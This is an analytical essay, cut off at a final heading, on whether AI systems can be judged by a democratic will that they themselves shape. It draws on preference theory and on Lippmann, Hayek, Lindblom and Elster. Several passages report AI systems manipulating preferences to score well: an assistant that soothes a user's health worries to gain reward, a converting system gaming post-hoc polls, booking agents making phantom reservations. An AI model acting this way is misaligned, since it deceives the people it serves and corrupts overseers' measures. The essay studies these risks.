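# Judging AI by the democratic will when AI shapes what citizens want

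## What is circular about judging AI by the will of the people it influences?

An AI system, or a set of them, is *aligned* if it acts as the relevant people want or would endorse. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a letter, the relevant person is mostly that user. Other systems affect a whole society at once, such as recommender systems (which select and rank what each person sees online, usually by predicted engagement), chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, and programs that summarise the news. For these systems, the relevant people are the citizens. One proposed test is whether the systems do what citizens collectively want, which is a problem because the systems also influence what citizens want.

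The *democratic will* is what citizens collectively want. People express it in votes, polls or deliberation, and some rule has to combine their separate answers. As *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how hard it is to find a rule that produces a collective ranking and meets several reasonable-looking democratic conditions at once.

A *preference-based benchmark* is any test that measures how aligned an AI system is by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Developers already build something like it into language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Human annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring function to those choices, then train the model towards answers that score well. Where annotators disagree,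 fitting the function is in effect an election among them. Under idealised conditions, it ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would, a classical voting rule that favours broadly acceptable options over ones that some people love and others hate. If developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, the ranking instead depends on how many head-to-head contests each answer wins.

Some proposals replace the annotators with the public. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes using voting theory to turn "the will of the people" into technical constraints, and cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had members of the public generate the principles for a model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) goes further and suggests consulting the affected population periodically, for instance by a vote, and updating the systems to match. The motive is sensible, since attitudes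 and laws change and a model fitted to last decade's opinions would serve people badly.

But by the time of the next vote, people have lived with the AI systems for a while. Economists call a preference *endogenous* when the institution or system meant to satisfy it also helped produce it. A harmless example is a taste for a dish that someone acquired by eating at the only restaurant that serves it.

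### The argument in steps

1. A society's AI systems are aligned to the extent that they do what citizens collectively want.
2. What citizens collectively want is partly an effect of those AI systems.
3. So the verdict on the systems depends partly on what the systems have done to citizens' wants.

Step 1 is the proposed test. Step 2 is a factual claim that already has experimental support. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Step 3 is a fairly modest conclusion that follows from the other two. How much it matters depends on the size of the influence. If AI systems change the views of one citizen in ten thousand, the standard is independent of AI for almost every purpose.

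The circularity is causal rather than logical. AI systems influence what people want, and those wants are later used to judge the systems. Decades ago, the political scientist Charles Lindblom used the word "circularity" for a similar loop between business and voters. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, come closest to stating the problem in this form. They argue that defining alignment as satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the same effect "performative target shift", by analogy with predictions that alter what they predict.

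The circularity concerns where people's preferences came from, which distinguishes it from two related, older objections to preference-based tests. The first is that people can want bad things. *Position* (2026), which proposes aligning AI to human aspirations instead of human flaws, notes that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms. The second, Arrow's, is that individual preferences may not combine into a coherent whole. The circularity would remain even if everyone's preferences were admirable and easy to combine.

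### A hundred citizens

Suppose a society of 100 citizens must choose between policy X and policy Y, and initially 60 want X and 40 want Y. With only two options, majority rule works and Arrow's difficulty does not arise. We can compare three AI systems, counting a citizen as satisfied if the policy delivered is the one they want.

| System | Effect on views | Policy delivered | Satisfied, by earlier views | Satisfied, by later views |
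|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None (60 want X, 40 want Y) | X | 60 | 60 |
| Converting | Moves 25 people from X to Y (35 want X, 65 want Y) | Y | 40 | 65 |
| Entrenching | Moves 25 people from Y to X (85 want X, 15 want Y) | X | 60 | 85 |

In a poll taken afterwards, the converting system scores 65 and the neutral one 60. Judged by the views people held before any system influenced them, the converting system scores only 40, while the neutral one still scores 60. The entrenching system delivers the same policy as the neutral one, so the two score the same by those earlier views. But the entrenching system scores highest of all in the later poll, 25 points above the neutral one, entirely because of persuasion.

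Suppose *m* of *N* citizens start out in the majority, and a system moves *k* of them to the minority's side and then delivers the minority's policy. Judged by people's later views, it satisfies *N* − *m* + *k* of them, while a system that leaves views alone and delivers the majority's policy satisfies *m*. The first system therefore scores higher whenever *k* is greater than the majority's lead, 2*m* − *N*. Among 100 citizens, it has to move 21 people if they are split 60–40, but only three if they are split 51–49. So the test is most vulnerable on closely divided questions, where a small influence is enough and is also hardest to notice.

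Y may be the better policy, and the 25 converts may have learned something true. But the later poll would also show 65 if the system had lied to them.

### Three claims that often run together

**A system can pass by changing the standard it is judged by.** The converting system does this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case with one person. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health earned more reward than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. The assistant has done well by her final preferences, though the Alice who made the request might be horrified by the result.

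**Several incompatible outcomes can each pass.** Suppose a system passes if a majority approves of the outcome afterwards. The neutral system then passes with X and the converting system passes with Y, although no society can have both. Each is a *self-confirming outcome*, meaning that it satisfies the preferences that exist once the system has brought it about. Carroll and colleagues also describe Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently wants never to see such material, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become one, he would want always to see it, even if he were to stop believing. Each policy is therefore fully endorsed by one version of Bob. This is a problem with the test rather than with anyone's conduct, because anyone using citizens' preferences to choose a policy would get two answers even if people had simply grown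 used to whatever they were given.

**Approval becomes weaker evidence of quality.** One reason for consulting the public is that a group may judge better than one person. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) notes that defenders of democratic alignment typically base this claim on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is more likely right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability grows with the number of voters. With 101 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all 101 instead take their view from one adviser who is right 55% of the time, the vote is unanimous but right only 55% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, raise this worry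 about language models. If many people rely on a few similar models, the public can agree because the models share leanings rather than because people share evidence. They concede that voters were never strictly independent, since newspapers and television also feed many people the same errors. The loss is a matter of degree, and a very reliable adviser would make the unanimous vote very reliable too, though the vote would add nothing to what the adviser had already said.

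This last claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose a system delivers exactly what citizens would have wanted without its influence, and also persuades them to like the result. It has not gamed anything, and perhaps no rival outcome could have won approval. The approval rating is still uninformative if the same persuasion would have produced the same rating for a worse policy.

Some evidence suggests that users can approve of an AI that influences them badly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that an exchange might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up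 more often than average, so a developer who relied on these ratings alone would have slightly favoured such conversations. The researchers measured potential and mostly could not observe actual harm, and they allow that some users may really want to defer to a machine.

### Beliefs, values and intentions

The 25 converts in the example may have changed their minds in different ways. Sharma and colleagues distinguish these using the case of a citizen who has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to think that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. That influences her beliefs, and a survey of the site could correct the error. Or she might know about the species but be pressured, without noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override protecting them. That influences her values, and a site survey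 can't settle whether the change was a mistake. In a third variant, her beliefs and values are intact, but she is short of time and asks the assistant to write her public comment. The comment misstates her position, so officials are misinformed about what she wants even though her wishes haven't changed.

Kanwal and Tran build the distinction into their mathematics. They describe a person at time *t* by a belief state *b* and a preference state *θ*, alongside the state of the world *x*. All three evolve together:

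(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

In words, tomorrow's world, preferences and beliefs depend, with some randomness, on today's, on the AI system's action *a*, and on *m*, the way designers have arranged the interaction, including what users see first, how the options are framed, and what users are asked. An ordinary poll measures only the combined result. It can show that someone now favours Y, but not whether *b* or *θ* changed, or whether *a* or *m* caused the change.

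The poll also does not record whether anyone meant it to happen. A campaign that pays for a chatbot to promote Y influences people deliberately, but many effects are unintended. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which recommendation algorithms built to maximise engagement produced political polarisation as a by-product. Großmann suggests that ordinary use of AI may slowly make people more willing to let machines act on their own, without anybody planning it. Intention matters for blame and for remedies, since a regulator can forbid a deliberate campaign, but an unintended effect involves no plan to forbid. The numbered argument has no premise about intention, so it applies equally to side effects.

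AI can also have the side effect of preventing people's views from changing. Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant that keeps a running estimate *M* of its user's values *V*. Because the user relies on the assistant, each exchange pulls the user's values towards the estimate by *α*(*M* − *V*), where *α* is the strength of the pull. The estimate lags behind the user's current values, so the assistant pulls the user back towards what they used to think. If 25 of the hundred citizens would have switched from X to Y on their own, but their assistants held them where they were, polls before and after would both show 60–40 and nobody comparing them would suspect any influence.

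### Many systems and no single goal

When one assistant serves one user, we can usually judge it by something besides whether the user is content afterwards. Alice gave her assistant an instruction, and its developer presumably wrote down what the assistant was for. A society's AI systems taken together have no such instruction or specification. Different firms build them for different customers, and the systems respond to one another.

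Getting each AI system right separately does not fix this. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three rival booking systems in San Francisco that make phantom reservations to secure seats for their own users, while the restaurants' systems overbook in response. Every system meets its objective, yet hundreds of people go without dinner while tables sit empty. How well any one system performs depends on how they all interact, and those interactions can usually settle into several stable patterns, some much worse than others. Großmann makes the general point that aligned parts can form a collective that nobody would call aligned.

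So judging a collection of AI systems as a whole requires a standard outside their separate goals, and the democratic will is the obvious candidate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) already uses "alignment" in this wide sense, as something an economy or a culture can have or lose. What people want was supposed to supply the goal that the collection lacks. But the collection influences what people want more thoroughly than any single system does, and in a way that is harder to trace.

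Suppose five systems, each run by a different operator, produce the 25 conversions by moving five different people each. An auditor who examined one system alone would find that it shifts opinion from 60–40 to 55–45, so X keeps its majority and the system has changed no decision. All five audits would be accurate, even though the systems together reverse the result. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues divide a society's capacity to govern itself into two parts. Citizens must be able to form and revise their preferences without systematic distortion, and institutions must register those preferences and act on them. A preference-based benchmark checks whether institutions act on preferences, so institutions that delivered Y to the 65 people who now want it would get full marks.

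## Did manufactured consent pose the same problem before AI?

The numbered argument does not depend on AI. If a government helps form the wants by which citizens judge it, their verdict depends partly on the government's own publicity. *Manufactured consent* is public agreement produced by the people whose conduct it supposedly authorises. Several twentieth-century writers thought much of the consent in modern democracies was manufactured. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave what is still the best reason not to worry much about this, although his reason applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

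### Lippmann and Schumpeter on the popular will

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, wrote of "the manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). A few years earlier, during the First World War, the British government and press had worked together to spread invented stories such as the "corpse factories", as The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* recalls. Lippmann argued that leaders shape their followers, and can do so because most public events happen out of sight. A voter in Boston cannot inspect the front line in France, so he relies on reports, and officials control much of what gets reported. France never published its casualty lists during the war. Britain, Germany and the United States released the losses from a big battle gradually so that people at home could not grasp the total.

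Leaders also attach policies to feelings that people already have. A politician voices a common grievance, wins trust, and then presents a programme that does not follow from it. Lippmann thought that if all such suggestion were removed from a crowd, people would still resent high prices or dislike a foreign country, but those feelings would not determine which policy to adopt. If he was right, removing the propaganda would often reveal no popular will on the question.

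Lippmann also quotes a case in which people changed the standard others judged them by. Captain Peter Wright, who had been assistant secretary of the Allies' Supreme War Council, described how publicists hid the generals' failures and inflated their successes. The resulting public support made even incompetent commanders almost impossible to remove. The generals read this coverage in the newspapers every morning and came to believe it too.

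Lippmann concluded that nobody could still assume that the knowledge needed to govern a democracy arises spontaneously from its people. He put his hopes in better measurement and reporting of distant events, and in citizens who examine how they form their opinions. He complained that political scientists had written a lot about the machinery that registers public opinion and very little about where the opinions come from, a gap that preference-based benchmarks share.

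In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that people know what they want in matters they deal with every day. Producers may have helped to create the demand for shoes, but people who buy shoes for years learn which ones suit them, and by then the want is genuine. Citizens get little such experience in national politics. In Schumpeter's account, the typical citizen belongs to an unworkable committee of the whole nation and puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Politicians, business interests and idealists can therefore shape what citizens want with the advertiser's methods of repetition and pleasant association. Schumpeter remarked that even the prettiest girl in the world cannot keep a bad cigarette selling in the long run, but that there is no equally effective check on bad policy.

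Lippmann had noticed the same difference. He thought governments could act freely in foreign affairs because voters did not feel the results for a long time. But French soldiers in 1917 could compare the promises of victory with their own losses, and they mutinied.

Schumpeter concluded that the popular will is largely a product of the political process and so cannot drive it. He admitted that the line between genuine and manufactured will was hard to draw, since genuine wants also come from past influences, including propaganda. He therefore stopped using the popular will as the standard and defined democracy as a method by which people acquire the power to decide by competing for votes. On this definition, a monarch who chooses his own ministers does not count as democratic even if the voters adore him and reject every proposal for change, because nobody can compete for the job. The political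 theorist Lisa Disch has since argued that representatives always help to form the interests they represent, so influence alone cannot disqualify them.

Schumpeter had another reason for not relying on approval. Napoleon, whom he called a military dictator, settled the conflict between the French state and the Catholic Church in 1801 and 1802. Schumpeter thought that neither side could have compromised so far in a democratic negotiation, yet both accepted the settlement once Napoleon imposed it, and it made his regime more popular. Napoleon would therefore do well on a test that measured only whether people were satisfied afterwards.

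### Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar argument about consumer goods in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that producing goods to satisfy wants also creates wants, directly through advertising and indirectly because one family's new car makes the neighbours want one too. He called this the *dependence effect*.

Galbraith thought even strange or frivolous wants could be worth satisfying. If demons filled a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, he wrote, there would be every reason to help him find some. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. In the same way, an economist cannot defend production by saying that it satisfies wants if it also created them.

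Suppose a household has ten wants and can satisfy eight. Factories then offer two new goods, advertisers make the household want both, and it buys them. It now satisfies ten wants out of twelve, which is two more than before, but it still has two unsatisfied wants. Galbraith thought economists had no right to assume that the number of satisfied wants measures welfare, and he put the urgency of a contrived want at zero.

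Galbraith was writing about economic priorities rather than elections. He argued that if much private production only satisfies wants that it created, a country cannot justify giving it priority by pointing to consumer demand. He also argued that wants open to persuasion can't be very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This second argument is weaker, because people can need a lot of persuading about something urgent. Schumpeter noted that until the end of the eighteenth century doctors did almost nothing to isolate smallpox patients, because the connection between infection and epidemics had proved so hard to grasp.

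Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), accepted Galbraith's factual premise. Our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. His best example is literature, since nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and he learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others. Schools try to instil such tastes and even employ writers to do it. If a want had no value because its supplier created it, all literature, music and painting would be nearly worthless. Apple is a newer example. Steve Jobs said in 1998 that people often don't know what they want until someone shows it to them, and the Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* points out that, by Galbraith's standard, Apple contrived the demand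 for the iPhone.

Hayek then accused Galbraith of exploiting an ambiguity. The claim that wants "depend on" production may mean only that people look at what is on offer, and at what their neighbours have, before choosing. It may also suggest that producers determine what people want. Hayek thought the first meaning was obviously true and the second false. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but each one's success depends on what the others do and on many other influences, and consumers still choose among their offers. Hayek expected the example of other people to offset the pressure even if each person heard from only one producer.

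Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He did not extend this concession to unwise spending. Some Europeans used to go short of food to keep up a respectable appearance, but this hardly showed that they had more income than they could use. Hayek also thought Galbraith's argument was politically dangerous because it would justify coercing people into spending their income on purposes that Galbraith preferred.

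### When the wants are evidence about whoever shaped them

Hayek was defending the value of learned wants, whereas a preference-based benchmark uses wants as evidence about the party it judges. Suppose a publisher supplies a country's schools with novels and also trains the literature teachers. The pupils come to love its novels, and Hayek is right that their pleasure is no less real for being taught. The education ministry then decides whether to renew the contract by asking pupils whose novels they like best. They choose the publisher they grew up with, but they would probably have chosen a rival if it had held the contract. The survey is a good reason to let pupils read the novels they love, but it barely helps the ministry decide which publisher is better.

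The Jane Austen half of the reply therefore does not rescue the benchmark, but the half about competition might. Suppose two rival persuaders address the same hundred citizens, 60 for policy X and 40 for policy Y. If one moves 25 people from X to Y while the other moves 25 from Y to X, the count stays at 60–40, although half the citizens have changed their minds. If the second persuader moves only 10, X loses with 45 supporters. Competition protects the verdict only if the persuaders are about equally strong, or if people can find out for themselves which of them is right. Voters cannot try two foreign policies side by side, as shoppers often can with two products.

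Competition also doesn't cancel the influences that rivals share. Car makers advertise different cars, but none of them advertises the bus. Hayek granted that the uncoordinated efforts of all producers jointly form part of the environment that shapes people's wants. He could treat this as harmless because his point was that no *particular* producer determines those wants. But the joint influence is what matters in a test of all of a society's AI systems together.

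Some of Hayek's allies accept Galbraith's reasoning where competition is missing. An article from the Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, finds the dependence effect strongest in government and illustrates this with a wartime poster urging Americans to buy bonds. This fits Hayek's concession, because taxpayers can't easily switch to another provider.

### Lindblom's circularity and its critics

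Charles Lindblom thought business as a whole was in a similar position. He and Robert Dahl had been leading pluralists, who saw democracy as bargaining among many groups, none of them dominant. But in *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom argued that business is far more than one group among many. Michael Walzer, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 1978, set out three sources of business's power. Executives make decisions about factories, technology and investment that customers barely control. Governments need that investment and must offer favours to get it. Companies also spend more on politics than anyone else, including on advertisements and educational materials that promote free enterprise.

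The last of these produces what Lindblom called *circularity*. Business and other elites persuade citizens to ask only for what the elites are willing to give. Voters then control the government, as democratic theory requires, but their votes express preferences that the elites helped to form. Lindblom applied this mainly to "grand issues" such as private enterprise itself, on which he thought businesses tend to promote the same view. Circularity therefore concerns the message they share, which competition does not challenge.

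He put it more bluntly in an interview from 2000, which Social Science Works published as *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*. He said preferences are not authentic and the idea that the masses control the elite has become "completely corrupted". He denied any deliberate conspiracy. Elites pass on respect for hierarchy and suspicion of equality, and eventually believe it themselves, much as Wright's generals did. Lindblom wanted to bar companies from funding campaigns, research or education, and saw no reason why markets would collapse without corporate advertising. His one hopeful suggestion was that a small group of attentive citizens might be enough to improve a democracy. He compared them to the perhaps 5 percent of shoppers who check the price of lettuce. To keep those customers, the grocer holds the price down for everybody.

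Circularity is hard to test. When voters do not ask to abolish private enterprise, Lindblom can say that business has persuaded them, and a defender of business can say that they like the results. Both explanations predict the same votes. Lindblom did allow that the persuasion was incomplete. Walzer reports that Lindblom thought indoctrination and deference were failing by the 1970s and workers were demanding more.

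Pluralists answered that influence comes from many directions. John Manley's *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), a critique of the school, summarises Dahl's claim that multiple centres of power tame one another and, in the long run, promote the consent of all citizens. This is close to Hayek's argument about rival producers. Some evidence supports it, because businesses do not reliably promote business. Around 1980 the Media Institute analysed the 50 leading prime-time series on American commercial television. Two out of three businessmen in them were foolish, greedy or criminal, and only 3 percent did anything productive. Companies' advertising paid for those programmes. Mobil, the oil company, also bought a full-page newspaper advertisement attacking Lindblom's book, and the publicity helped make the book a bestseller. Walzer replied that the competing groups are not equal, and union funds lagged far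 behind corporate ones. The television evidence is not conclusive either, since a viewer can despise a fictional tycoon without ever questioning private ownership.

Free-market critics mostly attacked Lindblom's politics. Robert Hessen edited a collection of replies to the book in 1981. His central complaint, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), was that Lindblom did not notice that if politics decides everything, it hardly matters whether the dictator is Mao or a majority of voters. This does not answer the charge of circularity, but it suggests limiting the damage by putting fewer questions to a collective will that somebody may have manufactured, although people's private choices can be influenced too. Lindblom had also proposed a remedy in which government would guarantee companies' profits in exchange for control over them, as it does with arms manufacturers. McNaugher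 (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, objected to the cost, arguing that many arms manufacturers accept such control because they have no other customer, and that companies with other customers would charge a great deal to give up their independence.

### Herman and Chomsky's filters

In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), whose title comes from Lippmann, the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky try to explain how a press free of official censorship can still serve the government and large companies. They describe five filters that news passes through. Wealthy owners run the main outlets for profit. Advertisers supply most of the income, so outlets struggle if advertisers don't want their audience. Reporters depend on officials and companies for a steady supply of stories. Powerful people can punish unwelcome coverage with complaints, lawsuits and campaigns, which the book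 calls "flak". The last filter was anticommunism, which made some positions disreputable before anyone had argued for them. Editors who have absorbed these pressures choose acceptable stories in good faith, so no one has to give them orders.

Herman and Chomsky compared media coverage of similar events. Polish secret police murdered the priest Jerzy Popiełuszko in 1984, when Poland was a communist state opposed to the United States. Herman and Chomsky found that leading American media gave his murder more coverage than the total for a hundred religious workers murdered in Latin American countries friendly to Washington. They concluded that public debate stays within limits that suit elites, and that the public's consent to foreign policy carries little authority.

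This comparison is stronger evidence than anything in Lippmann or Lindblom, but it covers only what newspapers printed. The second step of the circular argument also requires readers' wants to change, and readers may ignore or discount a biased paper. None of the older writers measured how far the press, advertisers or business moved public opinion, which is one reason their disputes with the pluralists never ended.

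### What AI changes

AI adds the ability to tailor persuasion to each person. Lippmann's leaders needed a symbol vague enough to unite a crowd, and everybody saw the same one. A chatbot can give a farmer and a shopkeeper different reasons for supporting the same policy. Neither sees what the other was told, so opponents have less to rebut. Tailoring also undermines Lindblom's hope that careful lettuce shoppers will protect careless ones, which depends on the grocer charging everyone the same price. A grocer who could tell them apart would give the careful ones a discount and overcharge the rest. Similarly, a persuader who knows which citizens check facts can be honest only with them.

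AI also makes persuasion cheaper. According to a later edition of Galbraith's book, American advertisers spent about $110 billion in 1987. Most of that money paid for sending the same message to a large audience. Arguing at length with one person required a salesman or a canvasser, but software can now do it for very little money per conversation. Economists have begun to model elites who pay to change public opinion when doing so is cheap enough. Cheaper persuasion could strengthen or weaken the benchmark, because it also lets poorer groups argue back.

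AI systems get much faster feedback than advertisers did. A cigarette company learned from its sales figures whether a campaign had worked, but rarely why. A recommender system records what each user did with each item, and a chatbot receives an answer to nearly every message. Developers can train systems on these responses, so a system may become persuasive even though nobody has a theory of persuasion.

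The small number of suppliers matters most for Hayek's reply, which assumed that many producers compete for each consumer. If most people consult a few chatbots with similar leanings, competition leaves those leanings in place. Hayek's second safeguard weakens too, since neighbours who use the same chatbot will tend to repeat its advice to one another. But a good chatbot could do some of what Lippmann wanted by explaining distant events to citizens who have no time to study them.

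AI can influence what citizens want without anyone intending it, as could Lindblom's elites and Herman and Chomsky's editors. AI also doesn't make learned wants less valuable. Someone who discovers Jane Austen through a recommender system gains as much as someone who discovers her at school.

Schumpeter's contrast between cigarettes and policies also applies to AI. If a chatbot writes faulty code, its user finds out when the program crashes and can try a competitor that day. If it persuades him to support a bad tariff, prices may rise a year later, but many things can raise prices, and he is unlikely to connect the increase with the conversation.

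## When is a shaped preference a poor guide to what someone wants?

People learn what to want from parents, schools, shops and friends, and, as Hayek argued against Galbraith, a preference is no worse for being learned. An AI system's role in causing a preference therefore cannot by itself discredit it, or every preference would be discredited. But some causes do seem to make a preference less trustworthy, and philosophers have argued about which ones since the early 1980s, mostly using examples that don't involve machines.

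### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls a preference like the fox's *adaptive*, meaning that it has adjusted to what is available. He used the idea to criticize utilitarianism, which judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. A utilitarian who keeps the grapes from the fox counts no loss, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

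Richard Holton points out in his preface to the book that the fable is slightly misleading. The fox is mistaken about a fact, because the grapes are not sour. In a clearer example, he would know that they were sweet and stop caring about them. Elster had made this distinction in an essay for Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*. An employee who misses a promotion may tell herself that her bosses fear her ability, which is wishful thinking about the facts. Or she may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is adaptation.

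Adaptation happens without the person noticing. Elster does not object when someone recognizes his frustration and deliberately sets out to want different things, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He calls this *character planning*. In a less than perfect marriage, a man can dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Elster associates the first habit with adaptation and the second with planning. He also thinks adaptation tends to overshoot, leaving people wanting less than they could have had. But adaptation and planning can produce the same preference, and then we can distinguish them only by looking at how the preference formed.

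Preferences can change through learning or through adaptation. Suppose a farm labourer dislikes the idea of the city, moves there, and comes to prefer it. He will still prefer it after moving back if he has learned something about city life, but he will soon prefer the countryside again if he has only got used to the city. Elster treats this reversibility as the main sign of adaptation, though an imperfect one, since addictions are also hard to reverse and are not learning. If people simply come to prefer wherever they live, a planner gains nothing by asking them where they want to live, because their preferences will come to match whatever he chooses.

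### Why Elster rejects want satisfaction as the standard

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Suppose factories made people materially better off but raised their hopes faster than their incomes. The invented figures below give the total satisfaction people would get from three ways of life, first with their village tastes and then with the tastes they acquired in town.

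| Way of life | With village tastes | With town tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Village | 10 | 3 |
| Industrial town | 6 | 7 |
| Richer industrial town | 6 | 12 |

Villagers with village tastes start with a satisfaction level of 10 and want nothing better. After industrialisation, they live in a town and have town tastes, and their satisfaction falls to 7. They would hate to go back to the village, but they now want a richer town that they can't have.

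A utilitarian who can only rank outcomes cannot say whether industrialisation was an improvement, because village and town life each rank higher by the tastes of the people living them. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction must conclude that it was a mistake, because total satisfaction fell from 10 to 7. Elster finds this conclusion unacceptable. The townspeople no longer limit their wants to what a narrow life offers, and he thinks such a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of contentment, because otherwise governments could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

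Elster admits a gap in his argument. The townspeople might be frustrated because they expected too much, and a utilitarian could reasonably ignore frustration that rests on false beliefs. A study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Perhaps those soldiers had inflated hopes, or perhaps soldiers with worse chances had resigned themselves to not being promoted. A satisfaction survey cannot separate these explanations, and Elster concludes that ethics has to consider the history of people's wants.

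He offers two practical ways to detect adaptation. The first is to check whether people are free to do otherwise. If a woman knows that she could refuse something and still wants it, necessity has not shaped her want. The second is to check whether people want things they can't have. Someone who wants many such things probably doesn't adjust her wants to what she can get.

His other check is for reversed rankings. Write *x* P₁ *y* if a person prefers *x* to *y* when one set of options is available, and use P₂ for a different set. Elster's condition is that there should be no pair for which

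*x* P₁ *y* and *y* P₂ *x*.

When someone's ranking of two options reverses, the reversal is suspicious only if the available options changed and the person learned nothing new about them. The second condition is needed because a good argument can also reverse a ranking. Losing the grapes may make the fox fonder of berries in general, but it should not make him switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. In one of Elster's examples, a free man thinks it would be better to be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he would rather be a guard than anything else, even a free man.

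### Deprivation, and two second thoughts about it

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) applied the idea to an imagined person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen, an economist, denies that such a person is doing well just because he is content. He also distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. People can learn to be happy without something they still value, so a satisfaction survey may miss those values. Sen and Williams add that people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. On that account, weak demand for freedom partly reflects how dangerous or hopeless it seems to ask for it.

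The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the same argument about women. She opens *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* with a story by Rabindranath Tagore, in which a doctor is appalled by the dirty women's quarters of a house and assumes that the women suffer there constantly. The wife who narrates the story writes that he is wrong, because people who think little of themselves do not see neglect as unjust and so are not pained by it. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum objects that judging societies by how satisfied people are favours the status quo for this reason. She wants to judge them by *capabilities*, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, and to guarantee some of these whatever people currently prefer. A woman who faces violence if she leaves home does not have the capability to vote, even if the law allows it and she has stopped caring about it.

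This picture can make deprived people look more passive than they are. A wife who eats last may know that she is hungry and that she depends on her husband's goodwill. Her choice is a bargain among bad options, and it is not evidence that she cannot think for herself. Serene Khader builds on this point in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), denying that adaptive preferences are generally a failure of autonomy. She defines them as preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions that do not support flourishing, and that there is reason to believe the person would give up after examining them and living in better conditions.

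The last part is a prediction, so outsiders can be wrong about it. They can check it only by improving the woman's conditions and talking to her. Khader's revision also narrows the case against preference-based tests. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) discusses the claim that poor women in the Global South come to prefer conditions that harm them. A defender of preferences can answer that when a woman chooses the best of three bad options, we can't tell from her choice how she would rank a good one. If so, a researcher who infers her preferences from her choices is mistaken about what she wants, and her preferences may not have adapted at all.

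In a 2009 article, Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences, which most people have. A student who learns she will never be good enough to play the piano professionally may take up teaching and come to love it. It would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really want to teach. Bruckner argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that they differ from the bad ones in how the person who holds them judges them. If the teacher stands by her preference when she reflects on it, it is not discredited because she formed it in response to her limits.

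It is hard to decide how much reflection to require. Bruckner concedes that people can reflectively endorse irrational things, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Reflection can also go wrong without the person noticing. According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, some people keep the reason for their preference but change what it means. Someone who wanted an interesting job might take a dull one and gradually start calling whatever it involves "interesting". Her endorsement of her preference would be sincere but very weak evidence of what she wants.

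Elster and Bruckner disagree more about the burden of proof than about particular cases. Elster is suspicious of a preference that fits the available options too neatly, while Bruckner presumes it is sound until the person who holds it disowns it. For a single person's career, Bruckner's presumption seems to me both right and kinder.

 

It is harder to extend that presumption to a whole electorate, because someone else may have chosen the options that voters adapted to.

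### Three tests, and a hard case for each

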